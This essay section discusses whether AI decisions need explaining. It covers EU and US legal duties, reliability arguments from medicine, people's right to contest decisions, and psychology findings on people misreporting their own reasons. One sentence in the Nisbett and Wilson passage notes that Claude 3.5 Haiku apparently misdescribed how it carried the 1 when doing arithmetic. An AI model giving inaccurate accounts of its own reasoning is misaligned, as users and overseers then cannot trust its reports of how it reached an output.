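Planes and cars mostly come under their own safety laws. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. A car's braking system isn't on the Annex III list, so Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of an emergency stop.

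| Rule | What people must receive | When | Can an explanation produced afterwards meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Normally within a month of asking | Yes, if it is faithful |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | After the refusal | Yes, if it is accurate |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision | Yes |
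| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting the system's output | Before use | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The means to understand, override and stop the system | During use | No |

Only Article 14 requires information at the moment of decision, and it doesn't require a written reason for each output. A doctor might need a written reason before accepting a diagnosis, while someone overseeing a fast machine might need only a warning light and a stop button. CERRE similarly observes that the time available affects whether someone needs an explanation of a single output.

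### The argument from reliability

A legal duty to explain doesn't show that explanations are needed. Some philosophers and doctors think that a good record can justify using a system that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that the drug helped. London adds that medical theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong, so insisting on an explanation could lead doctors to prefer a plausible treatment to an effective one.

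*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes the evidence a doctor would need to believe a system's output. Developers should have verified and validated the system and tested whether its results stay stable when conditions vary. It should have a history of successful use, and experts should have contributed their knowledge. Durán and Jongsma think this evidence can justify believing the output, but not necessarily acting on it. For example, a system might reliably predict that an operation would prolong a patient's life, but the patient might still not want it.

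Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, mainly because they think explanations such as heat maps leave doctors guessing what the model found. They recommend validating models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations for individual patients, but accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

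Demonstrating reliability can take a lot of testing. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that an emergency brake fails in fewer than one in 100,000 stops, a carmaker would need about 300,000 stops without a failure. Those stops would also have to resemble the ones drivers will meet, since tests on dry motorways give little evidence of how the brake will perform in snow.

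A model can also have a good record for a reason that makes it dangerous. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was right about past patients because hospitals had given them intensive care. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. London could reply that researchers should test such a model as they test a drug, by letting only some hospitals use it and comparing the results. That trial could reveal the problem, but patients might die first. Researchers found the problem by reading the model before anyone used it.

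This is a good argument for inspecting models in advance but a weaker one for explaining each prediction to a doctor, since the clinicians who saw heat maps from deliberately biased models still followed much of the models' bad advice.

Reliability is especially hard to demonstrate for loans. Suppose a bank approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 400 of those approved fail to repay. The bank knows that those 400 approvals were mistakes, but not how many of the 2,000 refused applicants would have repaid. It could estimate this by lending to a random sample of them, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

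### Reasons to contest a decision and plan around it

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for more than checking accuracy. They have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. For this, they need to know how an institution makes its decisions, so they can plan, and how it reached a particular decision, so they can object to a mistake or an unfair rule.

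Suppose 20 of the bank's 2,000 refusals happened because someone typed the wrong address. The bank could truthfully say that 99% of its refusals didn't involve this error, but that wouldn't help those 20 people. If they learned that the address had counted against them, they could send proof of the right one. An applicant who learned that they had too much card debt could pay some of it off before applying again, but this works only if the lender still uses the same model by then.

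The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. But an explanation achieves little if nobody has to reconsider the decision. The GDPR therefore also gives people the right to express their point of view, contest an automated decision and have a human intervene.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that a right to an explanation is the best remedy, because people harmed by an algorithm usually want action instead. They suggest audits could work better. An auditor could find that a lender refuses women more often than men with the same finances, which no single applicant could learn from her own explanation. But an audit of the lender's averages would probably miss 20 wrong addresses, so it can't replace individual explanations.

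### Do people explain themselves any better?

Critics of opaque AI may be asking for something that people can't provide either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that some demands for transparency apply a double standard. They think we should generally expect the same kind of reasons from an algorithm as from a judge, rather than a full account of its internal workings, because we accept a judge's reasons without asking how her brain produced them.

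The classic evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned a pair's position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

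In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, they hardly ever mentioned the pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide." When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students thought the pairs had probably influenced them.

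Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. They had readers rate the emotional impact of a passage from a novel, sometimes with parts left out. The omissions made no measurable difference to the ratings, but readers who had seen the omitted parts said those parts had added to the impact. People who only had to predict the effect said much the same. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, using general theories about what causes what. By that account, many of the reasons people give are post-hoc reconstructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have made a similar mistake when it described carrying the 1.

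These experiments don't show that the reasons people give are usually false. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, while a loan officer has a file full of relevant facts. The detergent experiment measured an effect across a group, so it can't show which students were influenced. If 10% of the students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it weren't influenced by the word pair, and "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true reason for some of them. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than when asked afterwards what caused their behaviour.

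Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, extends the comparison by putting people in the same category as complex neural networks, as systems too complicated for anyone to follow from input to decision. We make sense of each other by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works for a chess computer too. We can explain why it moved a knight by what it "wanted" and "knew" about the board, without mentioning its circuits.

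Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it also tracks the system's behaviour. "The model refused him because it took his debt to be too high" meets this requirement only if changing the debt changes the decision. This requirement rules out many plausible explanations of neural networks, including the imitation tree's explanation about income.

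People and machines also differ most on this condition. If a loan officer says that she refused an applicant because of his debt, nobody can erase her memory and show her the same file with less debt in it. A lender can run that test on a model in milliseconds. Because the test is easy with a model and impossible with a person, it isn't a double standard to ask for a tested reason only from the model.

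A scoring model can also make the same mistake about everyone it scores, which is a reason to examine it more closely than any one employee. A biased loan officer affects only the people she sees, and an applicant she refuses can try another branch. But if several lenders buy their scores from the same agency, a refused applicant may have nowhere else to go.

Still, Zerilli and colleagues are right to reject the demand for an account of every step. The CJEU also rejected it, because such an account would not help the woman who wanted a phone.

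### A braking decision and a loan refusal

The reliability argument works well for a braking car, much as it does for aspirin. The passenger and the carmaker both want the car to stop in time. The passenger has nothing to contest in the two seconds before a collision, and no explanation could change what they do. Mistakes are easy to see afterwards, because the car either hits something or stops for no reason. Engineers can count these mistakes, and add proofs and backup controllers where counting isn't enough.

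When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant and the bank want different things. The applicant has weeks to read an explanation and may know something the model doesn't, such as that a debt on their record belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records can't show how many refusals were mistaken. Even with a reliable model, an applicant who gets no explanation can't find out whether their own refusal was a mistake. The case for Rudin's proposal to require interpretable models when they perform as well as opaque ones is therefore stronger for lending than for braking, especially as credit data usually come in tables.

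People can also need a braking decision explained, but later. Suppose a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it. He never agreed to rely on the car's network, and he may have to pay for the damage. Even if the network brakes correctly 99,999 times in 100,000, that doesn't show who was at fault in this crash. Like the refused applicant, he needs to know what happened in his own case, and he can wait months for the answer.
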